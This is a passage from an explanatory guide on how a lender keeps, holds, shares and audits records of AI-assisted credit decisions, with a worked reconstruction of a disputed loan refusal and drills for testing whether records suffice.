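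Under the GDPR, an organisation may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, but the law doesn't set a number of months. The mere possibility of a lawsuit would justify keeping everything forever, so the lender should tie each field to a particular kind of claim and its deadline. The right to erasure does not cover data that the lender needs for legal claims. Applicants can require the lender to keep data it no longer needs if they need it for their own legal claims.

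The retention period for a policy update should start with the last decision made under that version. Suppose version 42 stays in force for two years. Someone refused under it in November 2028 could sue until the end of 2031, but a lender that deleted every entry after 41 months would have deleted P-311, the entry that explains the cut-off of 700, in April 2030. The lender should apply the same rule to the staff list and to the public keys that auditors use to check signatures.

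### Give each field its own period

The lender might choose these periods if German deadlines applied.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates, approvals and trials | 41 months after the last decision under that version | They explain later decisions and contain little personal data |
| Score, policy version, result and reason | 41 months | They are the core of any dispute |
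| Application and payslips, in a separate store | 41 months | Someone may need to check that repayments would have taken 46% of income |
| Total time the officer spent on the case | 41 months | It is evidence of real review |
| Each document the officer opened, with times | 12 months, unless someone complains | Longer storage would add to the surveillance of reviewers |
| Memory use, retries and similar technical detail | 6 months | Engineers need it briefly, and the AI Act's minimum may cover it |

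The twelve-month retention period for records of which documents an officer opened is a compromise. An applicant who sues in the third year will learn that the officer spent six minutes on the case, but not whether the officer opened the payslips.

The lender can also keep names out of the main log. The log would identify the applicant only by case number, A-5582, and a second table with stricter access would link that number to a name. Analysts could then study how a new cut-off affected applicants without knowing who they were. Under the GDPR, the log is still personal data for the lender as long as the lender can link case numbers to names. Deleting the second table may not make the log anonymous, because an unusual income and a postcode can together identify someone.

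Deletion seems to conflict with a hash chain, since removing the contents of an entry makes the chain fail its check. The lender can avoid this by keeping the personal part $p_i$ of each entry outside the chain and putting only a hash of it inside. It adds a random value $r_i$, stored with the personal part, so that nobody can find the contents by hashing likely guesses:

$$c_i = H(p_i \,\|\, r_i), \qquad h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, c_i \,\|\, h_{i-1}).$$

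Here $e_i$ is the part of the entry with no personal data. When the period ends, the lender deletes $p_i$ and $r_i$, including any backup copies, and leaves $c_i$ in place. The chain still passes its check, but $c_i$ no longer reveals anything useful. The lender has to build the log this way from the start.

AESIA's guide recommends that someone authorise and document every destruction of records. This documentation lets an auditor tell a scheduled deletion from a cover-up. The guide also suggests recording who reads the records, with what level of permission, when and from where.

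### Suspend deletion when a dispute begins

Once a dispute begins, the lender needs a *hold*, an instruction to suspend deletion of the records involved. AESIA's guide forbids destroying records that are part of a legal process until someone authorises it. The lender should place the hold sooner, when the complaint arrives, because months may pass before a lawyer files anything.

A hold on case A-5582 should cover policy version 42 and its approvals, the summary and the instructions that produced it, and Officer 9's role at the time, as well as the case itself. If the applicant alleges discrimination, the hold should also cover the records of comparable applicants, since the claim depends on how the lender treated other people. The deletion software has to check for holds every time it runs, and the hold needs its own entry with a name, a reason and a review date. Otherwise, the lender may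 forget the hold and keep the data indefinitely.

The lender must also send the hold to its suppliers. Suppose a software company runs the scoring model and deletes its logs after six months. If the applicant complains in March 2027, the lender has about two months to stop the deletion, but by June the company will have deleted its record of how it calculated the score of 690.

### Find out who holds the evidence

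Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation with the legal duty to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service commonly log what they sent and what came back, but often omit the model version, the instructions, the documents the system retrieved and the thresholds that shaped the result.

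Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical case similar to their bank chatbot example, but with the evidence split between two organisations. A vendor adapts a model that drafts visit notes and follow-up plans, and a group of hospitals and clinics uses it. When safety staff investigate delays in following up abnormal test results, they have to combine records from the vendor and from their own software, including records of how often doctors accepted a draft almost unedited.

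The AI Act doesn't close this gap, because Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under an organisation's control. If the software company runs the scoring model, the lender may not control the logs, and then it has no duty to keep them. A third company might run the language model that writes the summaries and store nothing. This is called *zero data retention*, and it protects applicants' payslips from a leak at that company. Little evidence is lost if the lender keeps its own record of the summary, the instructions and the model version, but otherwise nobody has one.

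The contract should therefore require the supplier to:

- return the exact model version with every result, and announce changes before they take effect;
- keep its entries for as long as the lender keeps the matching decision records;
- apply a hold within two working days of a request;
- produce any entry the lender names within five working days, and provide someone who can explain it;
- hand over the records in a readable form if the contract ends or the supplier fails.

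Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers to cover access to data and its return if the supplier becomes insolvent. For critical functions, the contracts must also give the firm rights to inspect and audit the supplier. A small lender may still be unable to negotiate with a large model provider. If so, it should save everything it receives and assume it will never see the provider's logs.

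### Check another organisation's log without reading it

A supplier can't show the lender its whole log, which contains other customers' data. It can instead return a signed receipt with every result. Let $q$ be the lender's request, $a$ the supplier's answer, $v$ the model version, $t$ the time, $n$ the entry number in the supplier's log and $r$ a random value that both sides keep. The receipt is

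$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(H(q \,\|\, r) \,\|\, H(a \,\|\, r) \,\|\, v \,\|\, t \,\|\, n\big).$$

The lender stores the receipt in its decision record. If a dispute arises, an auditor checks the signature with the supplier's public key and recalculates both hashes from the lender's copies. This shows that neither side has changed the request or the answer. The auditor then asks the supplier for entry $n$ and the few hashes that prove it was in the Merkle tree whose root the supplier deposited that day. The auditor sees no other entries, so learns nothing about other customers.

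If the supplier refuses to produce the entry, the receipt is evidence that the entry existed. But the receipt would still be valid if the supplier had run a cheaper model and labelled it version 3.2.

Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers and event formats for the same purpose. Each organisation keeps its own log, and an investigator can still assemble a joint history from partial records.

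### Who may demand what

In the EU, the people and bodies that might ask for the lender's records have different rights.

| Who asks | What they can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | A copy of their own data, and an explanation of some decisions | Other people's data and trade secrets |
| Data protection authority | Any information it needs for its work | The matter must involve personal data |
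| AI Act authority | The provider's documentation and, with reasons, logs under its control | Duties for systems like the lender's start in December 2027 |
| Court | Evidence relevant to the case | National procedure, which varies widely |
| Outside auditor | Whatever a law or contract grants | The client may define the scope |

Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision about them and the decision's main elements. The right covers most Annex III systems and applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Like Article 72, Article 86 has not been formally postponed but will probably have little effect before December 2027.

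Article 86 is broader than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions because it also covers decisions in which a person took a real part. It requires only that the deployer made the decision "on the basis of the output". Officer 9 saw the score and the AI-written summary, so the refusal probably qualifies. The lender could argue that the officer relied only on the payslips, and the log of what the officer was shown would then be important evidence.

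The right is weaker than it sounds. It binds only the deployer, although the provider is the one that knows how the model works. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. New consumer credit rules, for example, entitle borrowers to an explanation of an automated credit assessment, and member states had to apply those rules from 20 November 2026. The Act also sets no maximum fine of its own for breaches of Article 86, so the penalty depends on national law.

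### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what an explanation of an automated credit assessment must contain (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit standing insufficient. The credit agency, rather than the operator, held the explanation. An Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that the agency had not given the customer enough information, but the customer was still trying to enforce that decision when the case reached the EU court.

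The court held that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in a form they can understand. It could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. A mathematical formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step.

An organisation needs records to give such an answer, because a general leaflet about credit scoring can't explain what happened to one person. The lender could tell its applicant that repayments would have taken 46% of income and that the limit is 40%, so an income 15% higher would have met it. It is harder to say what would have raised the score from 690 to 700, because somebody has to rerun version 3.2 of the model with different inputs, and the software company may have retired that version. The lender should either require the company to keep old versions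 working or calculate scores for a few alternative inputs when it makes the decision and store them with it.

The agency had also relied on trade secrets. The court held that a company that objects on this ground must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in each case to decide how much the applicant may see. A national law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austria's did. The ruling concerns automated decisions, so it doesn't directly cover a refusal in which an officer took a real part.

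### How quickly organisations can find their records

Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) states that half of organisations cannot produce, within one business day, a complete record of the data their AI systems accessed. The figure has begun to spread from vendors' marketing into research papers. Kiteworks, which sells data-governance tools, surveyed 459 professionals with the research firm Centiment in the second quarter of 2026. Respondents reported that 17% of organisations could produce the record within an hour, another 33% within a business day and another 40% within a week, while 10% could not produce it at all.

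The survey's numbers are not very reliable. A table in the executive summary says 27% of organisations can produce the record within a business day, which matches neither the 33% nor the combined 50%. The survey also found that 33% send logs of AI access to a central platform while only 29% generate any, which Kiteworks acknowledges is inconsistent. Even with accurate numbers, a list of the files a model read wouldn't explain a cut-off of 700. A more relevant result is that 74% of organisations cannot log which model version produced a given output.

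*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) repeats the 50% figure but credits it to Kiteworks and the Ponemon Institute, a different research organisation. It treats the delay as evidence of inadequate governance under laws such as the GDPR. But the GDPR gives organisations a month to answer a person's request for data, so those that need a week could comply easily.

Arctera's *State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 500 decision-makers in finance, healthcare and energy. Only 18% said they start investigations with most of the necessary data ready, and 57% said they spend at least a quarter of the investigation gathering and reconciling data. Arctera commissioned the research and has a commercial interest in archiving.

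According to CFOtech US, which appears to describe the same survey, 71% of organisations using AI said they were very or extremely prepared to produce a defensible audit trail. The contrast with 18% suggests overconfidence, although an organisation may be able to assemble a record that it doesn't have ready at the start. Neither company observed anyone retrieving a record. The lender could learn more by picking 20 old cases at random and timing its staff as they find all the records.

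### What happened in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a related law that requires disclosure rather than logging. Employers using certain automated hiring tools must commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

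The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that is exempt. Nearly all the published audits showed results better than a common threshold for suspecting discrimination, perhaps because employers with worse results didn't publish.

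Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Even when the law required an audit, auditors could not reliably gather the evidence.

The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department.

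Complaints are a poor way to start enforcement of this kind of law, because applicants who never receive a notice don't know they have anything to complain about. Article 86 has a similar weakness, since people have to ask for the explanation. The AI Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide about them, but New York's experience suggests that authorities need to check whether deployers give these notices.

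### Do firms log less to avoid liability?

If disclosure is risky and enforcement is weak, a company may prefer not to keep records. A log that helps the lender defend one refusal could also show that the cut-off of 700 excludes a particular group, and a claimant's lawyer will ask for it. There is little direct evidence that firms limit their AI logs for this reason, but companies have let other records be deleted. In *Epic v. Google*, a US judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve internal chats, many of which its system deleted after 24 hours. The judge allowed the jury to infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case, and Google lost.

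That remedy applies to evidence a company had and failed to keep. A lender that never recorded its cut-off has destroyed nothing.

Other rules also put organisations that withhold information at a legal disadvantage. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can count towards a presumption of discrimination, which the employer then has to rebut. New EU product liability rules, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026, let courts presume that software was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence. These rules cover harm such as injury, so they could help an injured patient but not someone refused a loan.

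The US Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on 3 December for evaluating compliance at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Robinson (2026) explains that prosecutors should consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what people and the system did. They should also ask whether zero data retention was a reasonable choice given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence.

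*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) notes that the guidance creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular record-keeping procedure. The guidance matters only if prosecutors investigate a company, and few refused applicants will ever prompt an investigation. Still, it gives a company that chose not to keep logs a reason to write down why.

Logging less would weaken the lender's defense. A claimant can often show a pattern from the outcomes alone, so leaving out the policy version and the officer's reason would hide little. The lender would then have to rely on Officer 9's memory to answer the claim.

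## Reconstruct a disputed decision

Suppose an applicant complains in March 2027 about a loan the lender refused on 12 November 2026. A colleague on the same salary applied for the same loan that afternoon and got it within seconds. The applicant wants to know why the lender treated them differently.

The system scored the applicant 690 at 14:02:31, half a minute after the cut-off rose to 700, and referred the case to an officer. The officer refused the loan nine seconds after opening the case. At 14:02:40, another server automatically approved the colleague, who had scored 691. An investigator who had no part in either case has to explain both outcomes from the records.

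### Check the log and collect the entries

The investigator first checks the log's integrity, because every later finding depends on it. To do this, the investigator recalculates the hash chain and compares the result with the copy that the lender deposited with its auditor in November. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that a full check in NovaFabric, a recorder for AI agents, takes about one to two seconds per million entries, so there is little reason to check only the disputed entries. If an entry fails, any finding that relies on it is undecidable unless an outside record, such as the letter to the applicant, confirms the entry.

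NovaFabric also distinguishes intact timestamps from trusted ones. Anyone can create a certificate and sign a false time with it, so a valid signature alone doesn't prove that the time was right. The investigator needs the lender's clock checks for that day too.

The two case numbers and the policy versions lead to these entries:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:20:00 | Manager 4 approves Operator 17's proposal to raise the cut-off from 680 to 700 |
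| 13:55:00 | The lender publishes policy version 42 |
| 13:56:10 | Server 3 fails to load version 42 and keeps version 41 |
| 14:02:00 | Version 42 takes effect for applications received from this time on |
| 14:02:31 | Server 5 applies version 42 to the applicant, whose application arrived at 14:02:28, and refers the case |
| 14:02:40 | Server 3 applies version 41 to the colleague, whose application arrived at 14:02:37, and approves the loan |
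| 14:56:20 | Officer 12 opens the applicant's case |
| 14:56:29 | Officer 12 refuses the loan, giving the reason "affordability" |

Version 42 should have applied to both people, because both applications arrived after 14:02:00. The servers' clocks differ by at most 0.4 seconds, too little to change that conclusion.

The staff list from November confirms that Operator 17 was authorized to propose the change and Manager 4 to approve it. The log shows that Officer 12 saw an AI-written summary but never opened the payslips. The officer's nine-second visit could have been a second look at a familiar case, so the investigator searches for an earlier visit and finds none. The investigator then opens the stored payslips and calculates that the repayments would have taken 34% of the applicant's income, which is below the lender's 40% limit.

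### Give one finding for each rule

The investigator can now check each rule and return one of the three verdicts that Nian and colleagues allow.

| Rule | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Scores below 700 go to an officer (applicant) | Score 690, referred | Complied |
| Scores below 700 go to an officer (colleague) | Score 691, approved automatically | Violated |
| Every server runs the version in force | Server 3 used version 41 | Violated |
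| A second person approves a policy change before it takes effect | Manager 4 approved it at 11:20 | Complied |
| Officers refuse only loans within their own limit | The entry includes Officer 12's role and limit | Complied |
| Officers refuse for affordability only if repayments exceed 40% of income | The payslips give 34% | Violated |
| The reason for a refusal includes a fact from the case | "Affordability" is the whole reason | Violated |
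| A second officer checks any refusal made within a minute of opening the case | Nine seconds, and the entry states that nobody checked | Violated |
| The officer compares repayments with income before refusing for affordability | The summary listed both figures, but no entry shows whether the officer read them | Undecidable |

The applicant's referral was correct, and the colleague's quick approval was the mistake. The applicant was still right to complain, because 54 minutes later an officer wrongly refused a loan that met the affordability limit. A different officer should now decide the application again, without seeing the first decision.

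No extra log field could show whether Officer 12 compared two numbers, so the lender should change the rule to require officers to enter the percentage themselves. The software could then compare it with the payslips and the limit, and a reviewer could decide the finding.

The investigator should also look for other people affected by the same faults. Suppose server 3 loaded version 42 at 14:42. If eight servers share 20 applications a minute, server 3 handled about 100 in those 40 minutes, and about five of those applicants would have scored from 680 to 699. The investigator should also check Officer 12's other very short refusals.

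### Run the case again under both versions

The investigator runs both applications through both policy versions. Version 41 approves both and version 42 refers both, so the policy version caused the different treatment, not the one-point difference in scores.

The lender can safely replay a decision this way if the replay only repeats the comparison, without sending a letter or paying out a loan. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, similarly evaluates old requests under a different policy without running the agent again or repeating its actions. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) requires a replay to preserve only the facts that mattered to the authorisation. For the cut-off, those are the score, the arrival time and the policy. If the referral rule also depended on the length of the officers' queue, the log would need the queue length at that moment.

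Fixed rules should give the same result every time. Bhadane and colleagues replayed each of their 42 scripted cases three times under each configuration and got identical decision records. But they point out that if an input is recorded wrongly, the rules will consistently produce a wrong decision. If the software had misread the applicant's income, every replay would start from the same bad score, so the investigator also has to compare the stored input with the original documents.

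A wrong decision can also pass a replay if it followed the wrong policy version. The colleague's approval is consistent with version 41, so the error appears only when the investigator checks which version should have applied. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, reports a test with a similar limitation. Its replay confirms that the system picked the highest-ranked option that had passed its policy check, but does not verify the result of that check. The system's decision records answered all six questions that the researchers expected an auditor to ask, while an ordinary log answered two. That difference is unsurprising because the researchers chose the questions and designed the records.

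### Separate what the record proves from what it suggests

If the log is intact and its entries were true when the system wrote them, it proves the order of events and who had authority for each step. It doesn't prove cause, as Ojewale and colleagues concede. But replaying the decision with only the cut-off changed gives a different result, so the new cut-off is why the applicant was referred to an officer for a decision.

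The policy change isn't why the officer refused the loan. The applicant would have got it under version 41, but a careful officer would probably have approved it under version 42 as well. Nobody can rerun Officer 12's decision from that afternoon to find out what would have changed it.

Suppose the AI-written summary included the phrase "repayments may be high". The officer saw that phrase, opened nothing else and refused the application on affordability grounds nine seconds later. This strongly suggests that the officer relied on the summary, but they may have misread a figure, clicked the wrong button or refused cases to clear the queue. The investigator should ask the officer, even though the explanation will come four months late. Ojewale and colleagues likewise expect the bank in their chatbot example to interview staff even when it has a complete audit trail.

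The lender could test the phrase by giving other officers matched practice cases with and without it. If refusals rose from 10% to 25% when the phrase appeared, that would be good evidence that the wording influences officers in general, but it wouldn't prove what happened in this case.

Brandes treats a record as sufficient if it answers the necessary questions truthfully, whether or not the decision was right. The referral entry meets this standard, but the refusal entry fails because its one-word reason explains too little and the payslips contradict it.

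### Why a language model may not repeat its output

The investigator may want to know why the model wrote "repayments may be high". Running the model again on the same documents might produce a summary without that phrase, even if nobody has changed the model or its instructions.

Language models write by choosing one word or part of a word at a time. A setting called *temperature* controls how random each choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely option. But computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two words are almost equally likely, a difference that small can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may change as a result.

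The order varies because a server processes several users' requests together. Willison (2025) quotes research from Thinking Machines Lab that identifies the changing size of these batches as the main reason outputs differ. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the software divides up long sums. It also describes a fix now available in SGLang, a program for running language models.

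A lender that runs its own model can get much more repeatable outputs, provided it keeps the same model and software. It has less control over a hosted model, which the provider may update or retire. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as "a new experiment".

Setting the temperature to zero does not always make a model's output reproducible. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports that two small models gave consistent results on financial tasks at that setting, but the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did not in any configuration tested. Because batch size can affect output, the difference may be partly due to how each model was run.

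A model may reach the same answer in different ways on different runs. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 handle 50 invented data problems three times each. The model reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, every run quarantined a record with a negative price, but only the first run called the tool for escalating it to a person. An investigator who compared only the final answers would have missed this difference in escalation.

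The number of reruns also matters. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that $k$ independent runs all agree is

$$0.9^k + 0.1^k.$$

That is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A supplier that reports "consistent results" should state how many times it ran each case.

The stored summary shows what Officer 12 saw. To investigate how the model produced it, the lender also needs the full instructions and documents, the model version, anything the model looked up, any failed attempts and the settings actually sent. Settings are easy to record incorrectly. Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero for some requests that had not specified one.

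Some tools keep less by default. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to analyse safety hazards and normally stores only hashes of the prompts and responses. The tool does not guarantee identical output and relies on the hashes to prove what it sent and received. That suits an engineer who has the text elsewhere, but the lender could not recover the phrase about repayments from a hash.

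The lender can rerun its own software with the stored summary instead of calling the model again. NovaFabric supports this kind of replay, which by default fails if the software requests a response that isn't in the record. The lender could use the replay to check whether the officer's screen cut off part of the summary.

Existing records often lack the evidence needed to replay a decision. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) scored four sets of records from AI agents and found that each contained between 46% and 83% of the evidence it looked for. None met the conditions for replaying a decision with altered permissions or policies. Four sets are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

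### Remove one record at a time

The investigation reached a definite verdict on eight of its nine findings. The lender can find out which records the investigation depends on by removing one record at a time and repeating it.

| Missing record | Finding lost | What the investigator can still establish |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version, from the decision entries and server reports | Whether every server ran the version in force | The referral was correct and the colleague's approval was not, because the policy history still gives the right cut-off |
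| Time the officer opened the case | Whether the refusal needed a second officer's check | The payslips contradict the reason for the refusal |
| Approver of the policy change | Whether a second person approved it | Operator 17 proposed the change, and it took effect at 14:02:00 |

Each field missing from the log makes one more finding impossible to decide, but the consequences differ. Without the policy version, the colleague's approval could mean either that one server was out of date or that version 42 itself was faulty. The lender would have to fix that server in the first case and withdraw the policy in the second.

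The digital signature on version 42 shows that the approval system released that version, but without the approver's name, it does not show that Operator 17 and the approver were different people.

If the lender also loses the history of the cut-off, the findings on the referral and the colleague's approval disappear too.

### How far missing records can be recovered

Other records can sometimes fill a gap. For example, the opening time might be missing, but the log might show that Officer 12 decided the previous case at 14:56:12. If the software lets officers open only one case at a time, the officer had the applicant's case open for at most 17 seconds. That is enough to show that the refusal needed a second check, but not that the case was open for exactly nine seconds. An email from Manager 4 might support the claim that a second person approved the change, but it would be weaker evidence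 than a log entry made at the time.

A fact that left no trace in any record cannot be recovered. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an unprotected log after a complaint arrives protects it only from later changes, and someone may already have altered it.

They also cite *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments on text that several AI agents wrote together and for which the log is missing. Its method, *implicit execution tracing*, slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern set by a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later look for those patterns and estimate which agent wrote each part.

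With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. The best alternative that used only the wording got 73% to 77% right, and language models asked to guess the authors scored below 33%. The method had no significant effect on the agents' accuracy in two reasoning tests.

Finding the agent responsible for a mistake was much harder. The researchers removed agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks and applied three existing methods for identifying the agent at fault. The methods succeeded in 0% to 4% of cases without tracing and 22% to 24% with it. With the names intact and no tracing, they succeeded in only 35% to 54%.

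Tracing recovers some useful information, but an investigator who accused an agent on this evidence would usually be wrong. Tracing must also be in place before the agents write anything. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the experiments did not test deliberate forgery or removal. If several models had written the applicant's summary, tracing might help show which one added "repayments may be high". It could not recover the cut-off, the opening time or the name of the person who approved version 42.

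### Run a drill on sampled decisions

An organisation should find these gaps before a complaint arrives. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete audit of a single deployed system, so there is no tested procedure to copy. The lender could start with this one every three months:

1. Draw 20 decisions at random from about six months ago. Add five that are more likely to cause trouble, such as an override, an emergency change or a decision made just after a policy update.
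2. Give each case number and the list of rules to someone who had no part in the decision. Withhold any earlier conclusion about the case.
3. Have that person check the log, collect the entries, replay the fixed rules and return a finding for each rule, without asking the staff involved.
4. Compare the result with a record from outside the log, such as the letter or bank payment.
5. Ask a second person to repeat five cases independently.
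6. For every undecidable finding, name the missing field or unclear rule and assign someone to fix it before the next drill.

Withholding earlier conclusions is especially important if an AI system does the checking. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) tested AI auditors on cases where no earlier agent had identified the true source of an error. The auditors were much worse at finding that source when the report included an earlier agent's conclusion, even though the observations were the same.

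The lender should keep the following measures from each drill, with the random cases separate from the five chosen ones.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Complete cases | Share of cases for which the investigator found every linked entry |
| Decidable findings | Share of findings that were "complied" or "violated" |
| Matching replays | Share of rule-based decisions that gave the recorded result again |
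| Time to a finding | Median and longest time from receiving the case number to the last finding |
| Agreement | Share of findings on which both investigators agreed |
| Detection delay | Time from a violation until the log revealed it, and until someone noticed |

One successful drill is limited evidence. If the investigator reconstructs all 20 random cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If the investigator reconstructs all 80 cases across four drills, that limit falls to about 4%, provided the system has not changed much over the year.

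The lender could raise the share of decidable findings by dropping difficult rules, so it should keep the same list of rules from one drill to the next and explain any removal. A finding that staff broke a rule still counts as decidable, so a high share means the records are useful, not that staff followed the rules.

Detection delay needs two figures: the time until the log contains enough evidence to show a fault, and the time until someone notices the fault. When server 3 recorded the colleague's approval at 14:02:40, the log already contained enough to show that the approval broke the rule, but the lender found out four months later. An automatic comparison of each decision's policy version with the version in force would have caught the breach that afternoon.
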